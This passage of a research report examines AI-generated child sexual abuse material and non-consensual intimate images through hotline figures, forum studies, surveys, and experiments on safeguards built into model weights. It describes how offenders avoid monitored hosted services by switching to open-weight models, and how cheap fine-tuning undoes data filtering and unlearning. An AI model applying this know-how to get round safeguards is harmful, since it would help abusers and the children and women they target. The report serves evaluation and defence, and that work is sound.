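The second is that developers released several open-weight video models in 2025, and the analysts report that these immediately became popular with offenders. Most of the early videos the analysts had seen put a victim's face onto an actor in an adult film. By the end of 2025 they were finding generated scenes with several people and sound. They also believe that some people moved from making still images to making videos, although the IWF doesn't record this.

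The two explanations are hard to separate because a new model can lead people to make more videos, which prompts analysts to search for them and find still more. But more searching probably doesn't explain the whole change. If analysts had only spent more time in the same places, they would probably have found more still images too, whereas they found a third fewer. Either offenders had shifted to video or analysts had shifted to places where people shared videos. The quality of the videos also suggests a real change, since nobody could have found realistic videos of this kind in 2023.

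To distinguish growth in the material from an increase in searching, the IWF would need to publish how much time its analysts spent on each kind of site, or search the same sites in the same way every year. Neither measure would be perfect, because communities move, but a rise on sites that analysts had searched equally hard in both years would be much stronger evidence of growth.

### Figures for 2026

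The IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as CSAM in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026), a report by the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the 2025 total used in this comparison as 4,512, slightly below the 4,586 in the IWF's annual data. The increase is 38% if the higher total is used.

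This compares six months of 2026 with all twelve of 2025, so the monthly rate in 2026 was about 2.8 times the 2025 average. But 2025 was an unusually low year for still images. The 2026 rate was about 1.8 times the monthly average for 2024, which is still a large increase. The comparison covers images only, so it doesn't show whether videos continued to rise.

Children's own reports have increased too. Report Remove, a British service run with the helpline Childline, lets people under 18 ask for help removing sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that the children believed someone had faked or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may come from ordinary editing software, and wider awareness of the service could account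 for part of the increase.

The figures from hosted services are far larger. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports covering 126,226 pieces of content in the first half of 2026, up from about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025, according to newspaper figures that Pfefferkorn cites for the earlier period. The increase of nearly 70% could mean that more people tried to misuse OpenAI's services, that the company had more users, or that it became better at catching misuse, and the totals alone aren't enough to tell which.

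### Why hotlines see more of hosted services

Hosted services also report blocked attempts, so NCMEC can receive a report about an image that was never generated. But someone who runs a model on a home computer may make hundreds of images without anyone knowing.

The home user's images appear in hotline data as AI-generated only if the user shares them on a site that a company, an analyst or a member of the public can see. Someone then has to notice them, because hash matching won't detect a new image. Someone also has to recognise the image as AI-generated and record it as such, which companies often fail to do. If a social media company reports the image without marking it as AI-generated, it is counted as an ordinary report. Meta sent nearly 11 million reports in 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*.

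The IWF says it cannot see a substantial proportion of AI-generated CSAM, which is on offline devices and in encrypted exchanges between users. Its analysts have also seen offenders on some dark-web forums warn each other against hosted tools because a company could trace the user. People who appear in hosted services' reports may therefore be less careful or less experienced than those who don't.

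This difference can make a careful company look worse than a careless one, because a company that screens every upload and reports every violation will have far more to report than one that checks nothing. Pfefferkorn makes a similar point about Amazon, whose enormous total gave the impression that its models were unusually prone to making CSAM, when the company had been trying to keep abusive material out of them. OpenAI's large total is likewise evidence that it looks for abuse, but not that its models produce more of it than other companies' models do.

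Hotline reports could fall while the number of abusive images grows. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people each try once a month to make an abusive image on a hosted service, which catches and reports 80% of the attempts. The hotline receives 800 reports, and the other 200 attempts each produce an image. Then half of the people switch to a model they run at home and make 20 images each a month, 1% of which reach a site that finds and reports them. The hotline now receives 500 reports a month, 400 from the hosted service and 100 from other sites, while the number of images made each month has risen from 200 to 10,100.

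| Each month | Everyone uses the hosted service | Half have moved offline |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the hosted service | 800 | 400 |
| Reports of images made offline | 0 | 100 |
| All reports | 800 | 500 |
| Images made | 200 | 10,100 |

In this invented example, reports fall by 38% while the number of images rises about 50-fold. The size of the change depends entirely on the invented numbers, but reports could fall as images increase whenever the share of users that a hosted service reports is larger than the share of offline-made images that other sites report. There is no evidence that this has happened so far, since both hotlines' AI figures have risen. But a government that made hosted services stricter and then saw fewer reports couldn't assume that the policy had worked.

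Counts can also rise without any change in behaviour. The REPORT Act, a 2024 American law, required companies to report child sex trafficking to NCMEC for the first time. Companies sent 8,480 such reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the rise to the new duty and says it is beginning to get a more realistic picture of a problem that already existed. Similarly, if more AI companies started checking uploads, the number of AI-related reports would jump even if their users behaved as before.

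Surveys of children avoid some of this bias, because a child can know about an image that no company or hotline has found. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) cites an 11-country study by UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol, which estimated that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year. This figure can't be compared directly with the IWF's 8,029 items, because it counts children and relies on what they said, and nobody assessed the images. Still, the gap is so large that hotlines must see only a small part of the problem. Surveys also miss cases, because many children never learn that an image of them exists.

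### What records of a model's origin would add

Neither hotline publishes figures on which models produced the images it receives, or on whether those models were hosted or running on someone's own computer, so the totals can't show how much open-weight models contribute to the problem. The IWF says open-weight models are offenders' tool of choice. Its analysts have good reason to think so, but they base this on what they see in forums and files rather than on a published count.

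Childlight recommends separate categories for wholly synthetic images, altered pictures of identifiable children and mixtures of the two. These categories would help investigators decide whether a real child needs protection, but hosted and downloaded models can both produce all three. To show which kind of model was used, a report would also need to record where the image came from.

| What a report could record | What it would help separate |
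|---|---|
| Whether the file came from training data, an upload, a model's output or a post | Amazon's kind of find from attempts and finished images |
| Whether the model ran on the reporting company's service, another service or a private computer | Hosted from offline generation |
| The base model and any adapter, with the evidence for naming them | One model family from another |
| Whether a company, the public or an analyst's search found it | More abuse from more searching |

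Hosted services could fill in most of this automatically, because they know which model handled a request. It is harder to tell which model made an image found on a website. Some generated files contain metadata naming the model, software and adapters used to make them, and the IWF's analysts can sometimes read it. But users can remove the metadata, and people who want to avoid the police have good reason to.

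Watermarks are harder to remove. Amazon says its image models put an invisible watermark in every picture they generate, and that anyone can check for it with a tool the company provides. The models also attach content credentials by default, which record a file's origin in a standard format. A hotline that found Amazon's watermark could attribute the image to an Amazon model with some confidence. A missing watermark proves little by itself, because the image could have come from an open-weight model, a hosted service that doesn't use watermarks, or a camera.

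Many entries would therefore be "unknown", at least at first. The data would still be an improvement if the hotlines published the unknowns as a separate category, as NCMEC did with the 133,000 reports that had too little detail. Researchers could then see whether the identified images came mainly from a few model families, and whether the mix changed after a developer released a new model or a hosted service tightened its rules. Models whose software leaves metadata in image files would be easier to identify, though, and so would seem more common than they were.

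Better records would not reveal images that never leave a private computer. Police may find some of these images, and the models that made them, when they seize a device for another reason. If police recorded the models in a standard form and shared the totals with hotlines, they would provide some of the only direct evidence on offline generation, though it would cover only people who had been caught.

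## What forum studies and surveys say about the people who make the images

Friction is more likely to stop casual users than committed ones, so its value depends partly on who makes the images. Hotlines assess the images but often learn little about who made them. Researchers have studied these people mainly by analysing their forum posts and by asking members of the public whether they have ever made or shared such images.

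### Makers, teachers and people who only ask

*Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) examines an ongoing 4chan discussion devoted to making AI-generated NCII. The researchers collected 282,154 posts from 9 June to 21 November 2025 and analysed only the text. Two researchers labelled 400 posts by hand, and software developed from these labels sorted the rest. On 200 other posts, the software scored 0.85 out of 1 for recognising people's roles and 0.68 for recognising what they were doing, on a measure that combines precision and recall.

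| Role | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Discussing images or reacting to them | More than 80% |
| Making and posting images | 29% |
| Asking for images or help | About 3.5% |
| Teaching others | 1.3% |

One post can fit several roles, so the shares add up to more than 100%. They also count posts rather than people, because more than 95% of the posts were anonymous.

People who can't make images themselves depend on those who can, and they usually get nothing. The software found 17,702 requests for images, of which only 62 (0.4%) received a response. The true rate is probably higher, because the software had to recognise both the request and the response, which was its weakest task. The number of requests is also a rough estimate, because the software counted nearly twice as many image requests as posts by people asking for anything.

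*From Celebrities to Anyone* reports a much higher response rate for 4chan's board for adult requests, which it covered from 27 January to 8 March 2026. Of 16,876 requests, 22.6% received a response. The researchers usually counted a request as answered if face-recognition software found a sexual image of the same person anywhere in the thread. This method misses images with an unclear face, but it can count an image that someone posted for another reason. The two rates therefore aren't comparable, though in both studies more than three-quarters of requests went unanswered. The studies may also include some of the same people, since the discussion Medeiros and colleagues followed moved in November 2025, apparently to this board.

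Someone whose request fails can give up, pay a commercial service or learn to make the images. Medeiros and colleagues found that 75% of the requests for resources were for things people needed to generate images themselves, such as models and adapters. They could track only the 391 users who posted under a name. Of these, 172 posted images, and 71 of those had first appeared in another role. Forty of the 71 had exchanged posts with a teacher before they began posting images.

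The researchers conclude that teachers help turn onlookers into image makers. That is plausible, but they don't report how many named users talked to a teacher and never posted an image, so we can't tell whether the contact made a difference. Some of the 71 may also have been making images before the study began.

### Celebrities and private individuals

*From Celebrities to Anyone* is better evidence on who the targets are, because its researchers analysed the images as well as the text. They identified 15,902 synthetic sexual images and 8,203 videos in 80,366 posts. Software classified the images. The researchers checked 200 of the videos by hand and counted all the videos because more than 98% of those they checked were AI-generated sexual content. An AI model then judged whether each item showed a celebrity, a category that included anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one social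 media platform.

About 56% of the items showed someone who wasn't a celebrity. The researchers call this a major shift from the 4.7% found in earlier research. But that earlier figure came from the deepfake site that closed in May 2025, which allowed only celebrities as targets. Much of the difference may therefore reflect the two sites' rules, and the comparison can't show how quickly targets changed.

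The 56% is also uncertain. The classifier labeled 88 of 100 test images correctly, and if all its errors had been in wrongly labeling people as private individuals, private individuals could have been a minority. The requests are stronger evidence because 75% of them concerned people who weren't celebrities, and errors at that rate couldn't reverse so large a majority. Requests also show what people want more directly than finished images do, since the images depend partly on what makers choose to produce.

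The model hub Civitai bans models of real people, which probably does more to protect celebrities than classmates or colleagues. Members of the board had shared links to 864 adapters for making sexual images of particular people, nearly all of them female celebrities. A maker needs a set of photographs to train such an adapter, but newer tools can work from a single photograph. Stable Diffusion XL, the base model for many of the celebrity adapters, accounted for 36% of the wholly generated images of celebrities and 18% of those of other people.

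Medeiros and colleagues looked for signs that Civitai's ban had moved activity to 4chan. They found a brief rise in mentions of models, adapters and other resources in July and August 2025, and suggest that displacement from Civitai may have caused it. But their data begin in June, after Civitai announced the ban, so they can't compare the rise with activity before the announcement.

### How much depends on a few providers

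The later study found 61 named accounts that had each posted at least five synthetic sexual images or videos. Together they posted 4,981 items in 41 days, or 21% of the total. The most active account posted 780, about 19 a day, and the top ten posted nearly two-thirds of the group's items.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* describes these providers as the people who keep the community going, but the data support a more limited conclusion. Anonymous posters and named accounts that posted fewer than five items each were responsible for 79% of the items. The anonymous posts could have come from thousands of people or a few dozen, including the same 61 providers posting without their names.

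The providers' influence may be greater than their share of the images. They opened the five threads with the most requests, and requests peaked when the busiest provider started new threads. An active provider may encourage people to ask for images they wouldn't otherwise have sought, or people who already wanted images may have gone where they were most likely to get one. Some providers also set conditions. One accepted only private individuals, and another favoured requesters who gave the woman's name and their relationship to her.

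Some providers seemed to want recognition from other members. Others used their free images to advertise private commissions, which usually cost money, and included contact details. Removing a provider who sells commissions would cut off a source of images for people who can't make their own, but 17 of the 61 had also given technical advice, which other members could keep using.

### Why some offenders avoid hosted models

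Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation have seen warnings on some dark-web forums against hosted tools such as xAI's image generator, and bans on members who try to make CSAM with them. Members of these forums prefer open-weight models because a hosting company's records could identify them.

Offenders give monitoring as their reason for avoiding hosted services, which is some of the most direct evidence that it deters people. They also seem willing to accept lower quality in exchange for anonymity, since the foundation's report cites an estimate that open models are several months behind the best hosted ones.

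But the same observation is evidence of displacement, because the people giving these warnings had kept making CSAM by moving to models that no company could monitor. Analysts also can't see people who gave up when hosted services became risky, so we don't know how many people quit and how many switched models. The foundation doesn't say how many forums or members its analysts observed.

The preference isn't universal either, since OpenAI's many reports to NCMEC show that plenty of people still try hosted services. In the 4chan discussion that Medeiros and colleagues studied, Grok accounted for 13% of model mentions and Stable Diffusion for 12%. A mention can be a complaint or a question, so these shares don't measure how often people used either model.

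The finished images on the adult requests board are clearer evidence that people used open models. A commercial detector attributed 42% of the wholly generated images to Stable Diffusion and its successor XL, and 67% of the videos to Alibaba's Wan. These figures are estimates, and they exclude photographs in which someone had altered only the clothing. People may have chosen open models because hosted ones refused their requests, rather than because they feared being traced.

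Fear of being traced affects some 4chan users. Medeiros and colleagues found that experienced members moved some material to private groups on an encrypted messaging app, partly because they thought American law was less likely to reach them there. As on the dark web, people responded to the risk of identification by changing where they acted, but they did not stop.

Even committed makers are limited by their hardware. *From Celebrities to Anyone* reports that video models needed about 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, three times as much as a typical image model, and suggests this helps explain why images still outnumbered videos by about two to one.

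### What people admit in surveys

Surveys can reach people who have never visited these forums. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in May and June 2023 for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*. About 1.8% said they had created, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake video of someone. By act, 1.0% had created one, 1.0% had threatened to share one and 0.7% had shared one. National rates ranged from 0.3% in Belgium to 2.6% in the United States.

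The survey probably missed many people who had made only still images, because respondents who reported altered images were then asked specifically about deepfake videos. An earlier survey with a broader definition found a much higher rate. About 8% of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and Britain said they had created, shared or threatened to share a digitally altered sexual image of someone. Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, cite this result from their previous work. The 8% figure includes images made with ordinary editing software, so it is not an estimate of how many people used AI.

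Shame and fear of punishment make people likely to hide what they have done. But when a behaviour is rare, false "yes" answers can also inflate the measured rate. If one person in a hundred ticked "yes" carelessly or as a joke, that alone would produce a rate of 1%. Umbach and colleagues used a survey company that screened out automated responses and people who answered too quickly, which reduces this problem but can't eliminate it.

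The most useful evidence on how young people find the tools comes from Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), a report by an American child-safety organisation. Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the United States in September and October 2024. Only 24 of them, or 2%, said they had used technology to make a sexual deepfake of someone else. Of these 24:

- 71% had found a tool through social media, 53% through a search engine and 25% through a direct link from someone;
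- 70% had downloaded an app from their device's app store;
- 65% had shared what they made, including 30% who shared it with people at their school;
- 62% had made images of an adult and 36% of a minor.

The 24 respondents gave reasons such as sexual curiosity, revenge on a bully and a dare from friends. Each person counts for about four percentage points, and even a simple random sample of 24 would have a margin of error of about 18 points on the social media figure. Some respondents also named ordinary photo editors, so some may not have used a nudification tool. Still, the answers suggest that many young makers find tools through large companies that could remove or hide them.

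Far more young people say they know someone who has made these images than admit to making them. Education Week (2025) reports that 13% of teenagers in the same survey knew someone who had used AI to create or pass on sexual deepfakes of minors. In an earlier survey of 1,040 children aged 9 to 17, Thorn (2024) found that about one in ten knew of friends or classmates who had made such images of other children.

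This gap could exist even if everyone answered honestly. If 1% of teenagers had made an image and 13 different classmates knew about each of them, 13% would know a maker. Underreporting is still likely, partly because Thorn recruited the under-18s in its 2024 survey through their parents or carers. The Los Angeles Times' *More than 1 in 10 students say they know of peers who* (2024) reported a similar gap for real photographs in Thorn's earlier survey. Almost a quarter of those aged 13 to 17 had been sent or shown a classmate's or peer's nude image without that person's knowledge, while only 7% admitted sharing one.

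Interviews can explore motives in more depth, but with even fewer people. In June 2024 Flynn and colleagues interviewed 10 Australians who had made, shared or threatened to make or share sexual deepfakes, and 15 victims. They found participants through a recruitment company and paid them a small fee. People who feared the police or felt deeply ashamed would have been unlikely to volunteer. The researchers report that perpetrators had a range of motives, justified their behaviour and played down the harm. They also cite an American study in which some people who had shared real intimate images said they did it for fun with a friend or "for the upvotes". 4chan's providers seem to want similar recognition.

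### Committed and casual users

The forum studies and Thorn's survey describe people who differ in how they find tools and what they want from the images.

| | Active makers on 4chan | Young makers in Thorn's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tools | Models, adapters and advice shared by members | Social media, search engines and app stores |
| Apparent or stated motives | Recognition and paid commissions | Curiosity, sexual pleasure, revenge and dares |
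| Audience | Strangers on public threads and in private groups | Often people they know, or nobody |
| People the study misses | Those who never post | Those who won't admit it |

The contrast is real but probably exaggerated, because the researchers looked for different things in different places. A forum study includes only people who have posted, and prolific posters dominate the data. A survey gives equal weight to someone who made one image and someone who made thousands. Some of Thorn's 24 respondents could also have been active on a forum. The studies support a distinction between committed and casual users, but none of them measured how many images each person makes in private, so they can't replace the invented numbers in the earlier example.

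Arrests are also an unreliable sample of the people who make these images. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that more than 80% of the people arrested over a wave of sexual deepfakes in South Korea in 2024 were teenagers. This could reflect widespread casual use among young people, but teenagers who target classmates may also be much easier for the police to find than adults who share images anonymously.

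People who promote commercial nudification tools on Reddit seem to respond to small changes in incentives. Medeiros and colleagues searched 78,308 posts and comments on six forums about sexual AI images and found 3,683 that mentioned a commercial nudification service. About two-thirds of the 1,543 people who wrote them had shared a referral link, which could earn them credits. The average promoter had posted such links only two or three times. In October 2025 one service gave itself the right to end its rewards and remove users' credits. Promotion of it then fell sharply, although some people moved to competitors. The researchers counted mentions, not images, so the change may have reduced advertising more than use.

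Many people who post requests on 4chan are committed but unskilled. They can't make an image themselves, but they have found a specialised board and are willing to give a stranger a photograph of someone they know. Removing an app could send some of its users to a board like this. Most of their requests would probably go unanswered, but a persistent user could also find the models and advice needed to make images without a provider.

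## Experiments on safeguards built into the weights

Someone who runs a model on their own computer can bypass every check outside it, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights. People can cheaply remove refusals that a developer adds after the main training, so researchers have looked for safeguards that last longer. Some researchers keep unwanted material out of the training data, and others train the model in ways meant to make an unwanted ability hard to add later.

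Researchers test such a safeguard by trying to undo it. They train the protected model further on the kind of material it was meant not to learn, and check at intervals how close it comes to a similar model without the safeguard. They measure this training in steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly, or in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads. They call a safeguard tamper-resistant if undoing it takes a lot of training.

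*TamperBench* (2026), a collection of such tests, points out that evaluators often check only the original model. Even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken its safeguards, so a company that adapts a model for its customers might lose some protection without meaning to.

### Leaving a subject out of a language model's training

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites research suggesting that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage of training. An attacker therefore has to teach a model any subject that was missing from that stage.

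O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They used a language model to compile a list of specialist terms and found at least two of them in about 8% of the training documents. The stricter version of their filter removed all of these documents. The milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless ones in the last part of the training data, which nearly halved the number removed there. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

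The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) from scratch, with and without filtering. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. They left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, because always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original test. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the biology questions and about as well on other subjects.

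O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by training them on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, across 10,000 steps. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining. Training the filtered models on unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge.

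In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat ten thousand steps of training as enough to restore the lost knowledge, and estimate that one such run would cost about $50 in rented computing. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the 550 billion used to train the model. The $50 estimate leaves out the suitable text and some technical skill that an attacker would also need.

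Maiwald and colleagues found similar costs in their own experiment. They trained models to predict protein sequences, leaving out proteins from viruses, and then fine-tuned them on the missing data. It cost roughly $15 to restore the lost performance of a model with 650 million parameters and $47–79 for one with 3 billion. An individual could afford any of these amounts, though the cost rose with size and could be higher for the largest models. Only one person has to pay, since anyone who retrains a model can upload the result for others.

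Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer with each question, the filtered models did well. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, largely prevented this. But none of the models withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text. Image editing has a similar weakness, because a user can upload a photograph of the victim's face to a model that was never trained on images of that person.

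### Suppressing a subject as well as filtering it

Filtering can be more precise if it removes individual tokens and keeps the rest of the document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medical text for their largest models. That figure measures how far the filter set back the original learning, not how much work it would take to restore the knowledge.

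Unlearning instead tries to suppress knowledge that a model already has, usually after pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried suppressing a subject throughout pretraining. They removed medical documents from the data, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they used some of the removed documents for one step in the opposite direction, which made the model worse at predicting medical text.

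They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table shows how many tokens this took for the smallest and largest models.

| Safeguard | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
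| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents and suppressing the subject during pretraining | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the largest model about 20 times as hard to retrain as filtering alone did, and its advantage over filtering grew with model size. It had little effect on general text, though the model became somewhat worse at biology, the most closely related subject. But 2.09 million tokens is only 15 or 20 books' worth of text, about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. After a longer attack on the two largest models, the suppressed versions did at least as well on medical questions as those with token filtering.

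These token counts can't be compared directly with the 305 million in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model predicted medical text well enough, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested models with questions about specialist facts, which a model may learn much more slowly. A claim that a safeguard resists a certain number of steps or tokens therefore means little without a description of the test.

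### Image models that resist retraining

It is unclear how well these results apply to image models. A specialist scientific subject consists of many separate facts, but a few dozen pictures may be enough to teach an image model a new face or style. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet fully understand how data filtering affects an image model's resistance to harmful fine-tuning.

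They cite as a sign of progress an unlearning method that made an image model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, resist up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content. *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which alternates between two kinds of training. The model trains normally on harmless pictures to keep its general ability. On unwanted pictures, the training makes the model's predictions worse and pushes its internal signals towards random noise. This is meant to make the unwanted concept hard to relearn.

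To test defences against sexual content, Abdalla and colleagues split 40 explicit images into two sets, one to build the defence and one to attack it. They compared results after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 training steps. A model protected by an older erasure method quickly recovered the ability to make explicit images. Another method blocked them but also made the model worse at learning harmless subjects. With GIFT, the model still produced noise or failed pictures when asked for explicit content, and it could learn a harmless subject.

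Abdalla and colleagues support the 2,500-step figure with sample pictures, not a measured rate of explicit images, and 2,500 is the last step they show. The attack used only part of a set of 40 images, whereas someone making an adapter could collect hundreds. The protection was also weaker for artistic styles. The model produced nothing in the style of Van Gogh until about step 600, then began to imitate the pictures used in the attack. The researchers protected against one concept at a time and say the method doesn't guarantee full immunity. Their experiment shows that such a defence is possible, but it is weak evidence that the defence would hold up after a public release.

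Removing every abusive image from the training data may not stop a model from making CSAM, because it can combine things it learned separately. One proposal is to remove all pictures of children as well, which would require software that reliably finds them. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested this idea with a lawful substitute, pictures of children wearing glasses. Even the best detectors missed so many children that the filtered model could still make such pictures without much difficulty and without any retraining. People also disagreed about whether some of the pictures showed a child. According to the study, even perfect detection might not be enough once a model's weights are public.

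### Stable Diffusion 2.0

The best-known real-world example of data filtering is Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI released in November 2022, three months after version 1.0. The company had used an automated filter to remove adult content from the training data. Kamachee and colleagues later searched Civitai for derivatives of each version and counted how many the site classed as sexual.

The researchers found 37,075 sexual derivatives of version 1 and 186 of version 2, a 199-fold difference. But a model that few people use will have few derivatives of any kind. The researchers also published the ratio of sexual to ordinary derivatives, which lets us estimate the number of ordinary ones.

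| Derivatives on Civitai | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 37,075 | 186 | 199-fold |
| Ordinary (estimated) | About 76,000 | About 930 | About 81-fold |
| Sexual for each ordinary one | 0.49 | 0.20 | About 2.5-fold |

Most of the 199-fold difference therefore reflects how unpopular version 2 was for every purpose. Comparing 0.49 with 0.20 is fairer because it accounts for this. If version 2 had attracted sexual derivatives at version 1's rate, it would have had about 460, but it had 186, about 60% fewer.

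This 60% is also an imperfect measure of the filter's effect. Some people on Reddit said they had abandoned version 2 because it couldn't make sexual images. If they also stopped using it for ordinary projects, the filter reduced the number of ordinary derivatives too, and the ratio understates its effect. On the other hand, Stability AI changed other parts of the model at the same time, and users complained that it was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. Those weaknesses could have discouraged people who wanted sexual images of celebrities even without the filter. Version 1 also had a head start and a growing collection of adapters that didn't work with version 2.

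Kamachee and colleagues call Stable Diffusion 2.0 a "notable empirical success story" for filtering. That seems right for Civitai, where hardly anyone used version 2 for sexual images. But that low use doesn't show that people made fewer such images overall, because version 1 was still available and could make them. This also gave people little reason to retrain version 2, so its history is weak evidence of how hard retraining would have been.

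### Wan 2.1

Wan 2.1, Alibaba's video model, had the opposite outcome. In its technical report, Alibaba said it had scored all the training data for sexual content to "systematically evaluate and filter inappropriate content". Yet the Wan family became the most popular choice for sexual video on Civitai, according to counts by Kamachee and colleagues.

Alibaba published no details of the filter and didn't reply to the researchers' questions. The filter may have removed only the most explicit material, or missed a lot of it. It could also have worked well, with users later adding the missing ability through fine-tuning. The counts of derivatives can't distinguish these explanations, but testing the original model for sexual content would help.

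A filter is probably less effective when the filtered model is clearly better than its rivals. Users who disliked Stable Diffusion 2.0 could return to version 1 and lose little. If Wan made much better videos than the alternatives, users had a good reason to do the extra training. Developers of leading models may therefore need stronger safeguards than developers of average ones.

### What developers disclose

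Researchers could learn more from such cases if developers described their safeguards. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for the ten families of video models they had compared, and looked for five measures against NCII.

| Measure | Developers mentioning it | Developers giving it at least a paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering or curating training data | 4 of 10 | 0 |
| Safety fine-tuning, unlearning or tamper resistance | 1 of 10 | 1 |
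| Testing for sexual content | 1 of 10 | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Mentioning NCII in the licence | 5 of 10 | 3 |

Developers most often mentioned the licence, which does the least to prevent misuse of a downloaded model. No developer reported testing a model after harmful fine-tuning. The developers of two model families, LTX-Video and SeedVR2, mentioned none of the five measures in their reports. The researchers wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply, from the makers of CogVideoX, who said they had done some filtering and testing but did not say how much.

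A developer that doesn't report any safeguards may still have used some. Kamachee and colleagues read only English-language reports, and some of the developers are based in countries where English isn't the official language. A company may also avoid describing a safeguard so that others can't criticize its weaknesses. But without more detail, nobody outside these companies can work out which safeguards made a difference.

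Developers of language models haven't been much more open about filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading companies said they had removed harmful material from their training data, but none said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result.

### Tests a hub could run on uploads

Regardless of what the base model's developer did, a hub can test a model when someone uploads it instead of trusting the uploader's description. Researchers have proposed tests that examine an adapter's weights, the images it produces, or both.

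Examining the weights is especially useful for CSAM, because a hub can't lawfully generate such images to test whether an adapter produces them. Africa and colleagues look in an adapter's weights for traces of training on a particular kind of material. Their method takes little computing and doesn't require prompts, images or running the model, so a hub could apply it to every upload.

*Evaluation without Generation* uses a similar approach to test only whether someone trained an adapter directly on CSAM. A useful test has to recognise signs of the material itself, not just the habits of one uploader or the settings of one training program. It would still miss harmful combinations of adapters.

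*Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) describes a test that finds the main concept an adapter's creator wanted to add, without requiring the tester to specify what to look for. It examines both the adapter's weights and what the adapter generates. This could help a hub find a real person's likeness behind a name such as "Test model". But a hub couldn't safely use the test to look for CSAM, since it involves generating images.

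AI Forensics' prototype for Hugging Face's image-editing demos checks finished pictures. Bouchaud and Faddoul argue that a test for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) should check whether the person in the uploaded picture is still recognisable in the result, as well as looking for nudity, because adults can make sexual images lawfully. Their method therefore measures how similar the faces in the two pictures are and whether the new picture is sexual. In August 2026 the prototype found several demos that could undress people in uploaded pictures.

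Both measurements can go wrong. A stricter threshold for face similarity misses more victims, while a looser one flags more pictures of other people. A nudity detector can miss sexualised pictures of clothed people. The method doesn't cover sexual images of celebrities made without an uploaded photograph, though Bouchaud and Faddoul suggest adding celebrity recognition for these. They don't report how often the prototype was wrong or what it cost to run, so the prototype shows that automatic testing is possible, but not that such testing is accurate enough to remove demos without human review.

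Harmful uploads are a small minority, so even a test with low error rates can flag mostly harmless files. Suppose a hub has 100,000 adapters, of which 500 are harmful, and its test catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The hub would find 475 harmful adapters but also flag 1,990 harmless ones, so about four in five flags would be wrong. At ten minutes per file, reviewing all 2,465 flagged files would take about 410 hours. A large hub could manage that, and could start with the most popular files, but it shouldn't delete everything the test flags.

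### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

The release of GLM-5.3, a language model with strong hacking abilities, showed how little of a developer's protection may remain once the weights are published. Baptista and Chen reported in August 2026 that its developer, Z.ai, had first postponed publishing the weights, saying it would release them in about two weeks, after assessing the model's security and strengthening its safeguards. A researcher at Concordia AI told them that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason for such a delay before.

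*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights. Z.ai also planned to limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users, a restriction that a company can enforce on its own servers but not on a copy someone runs privately.

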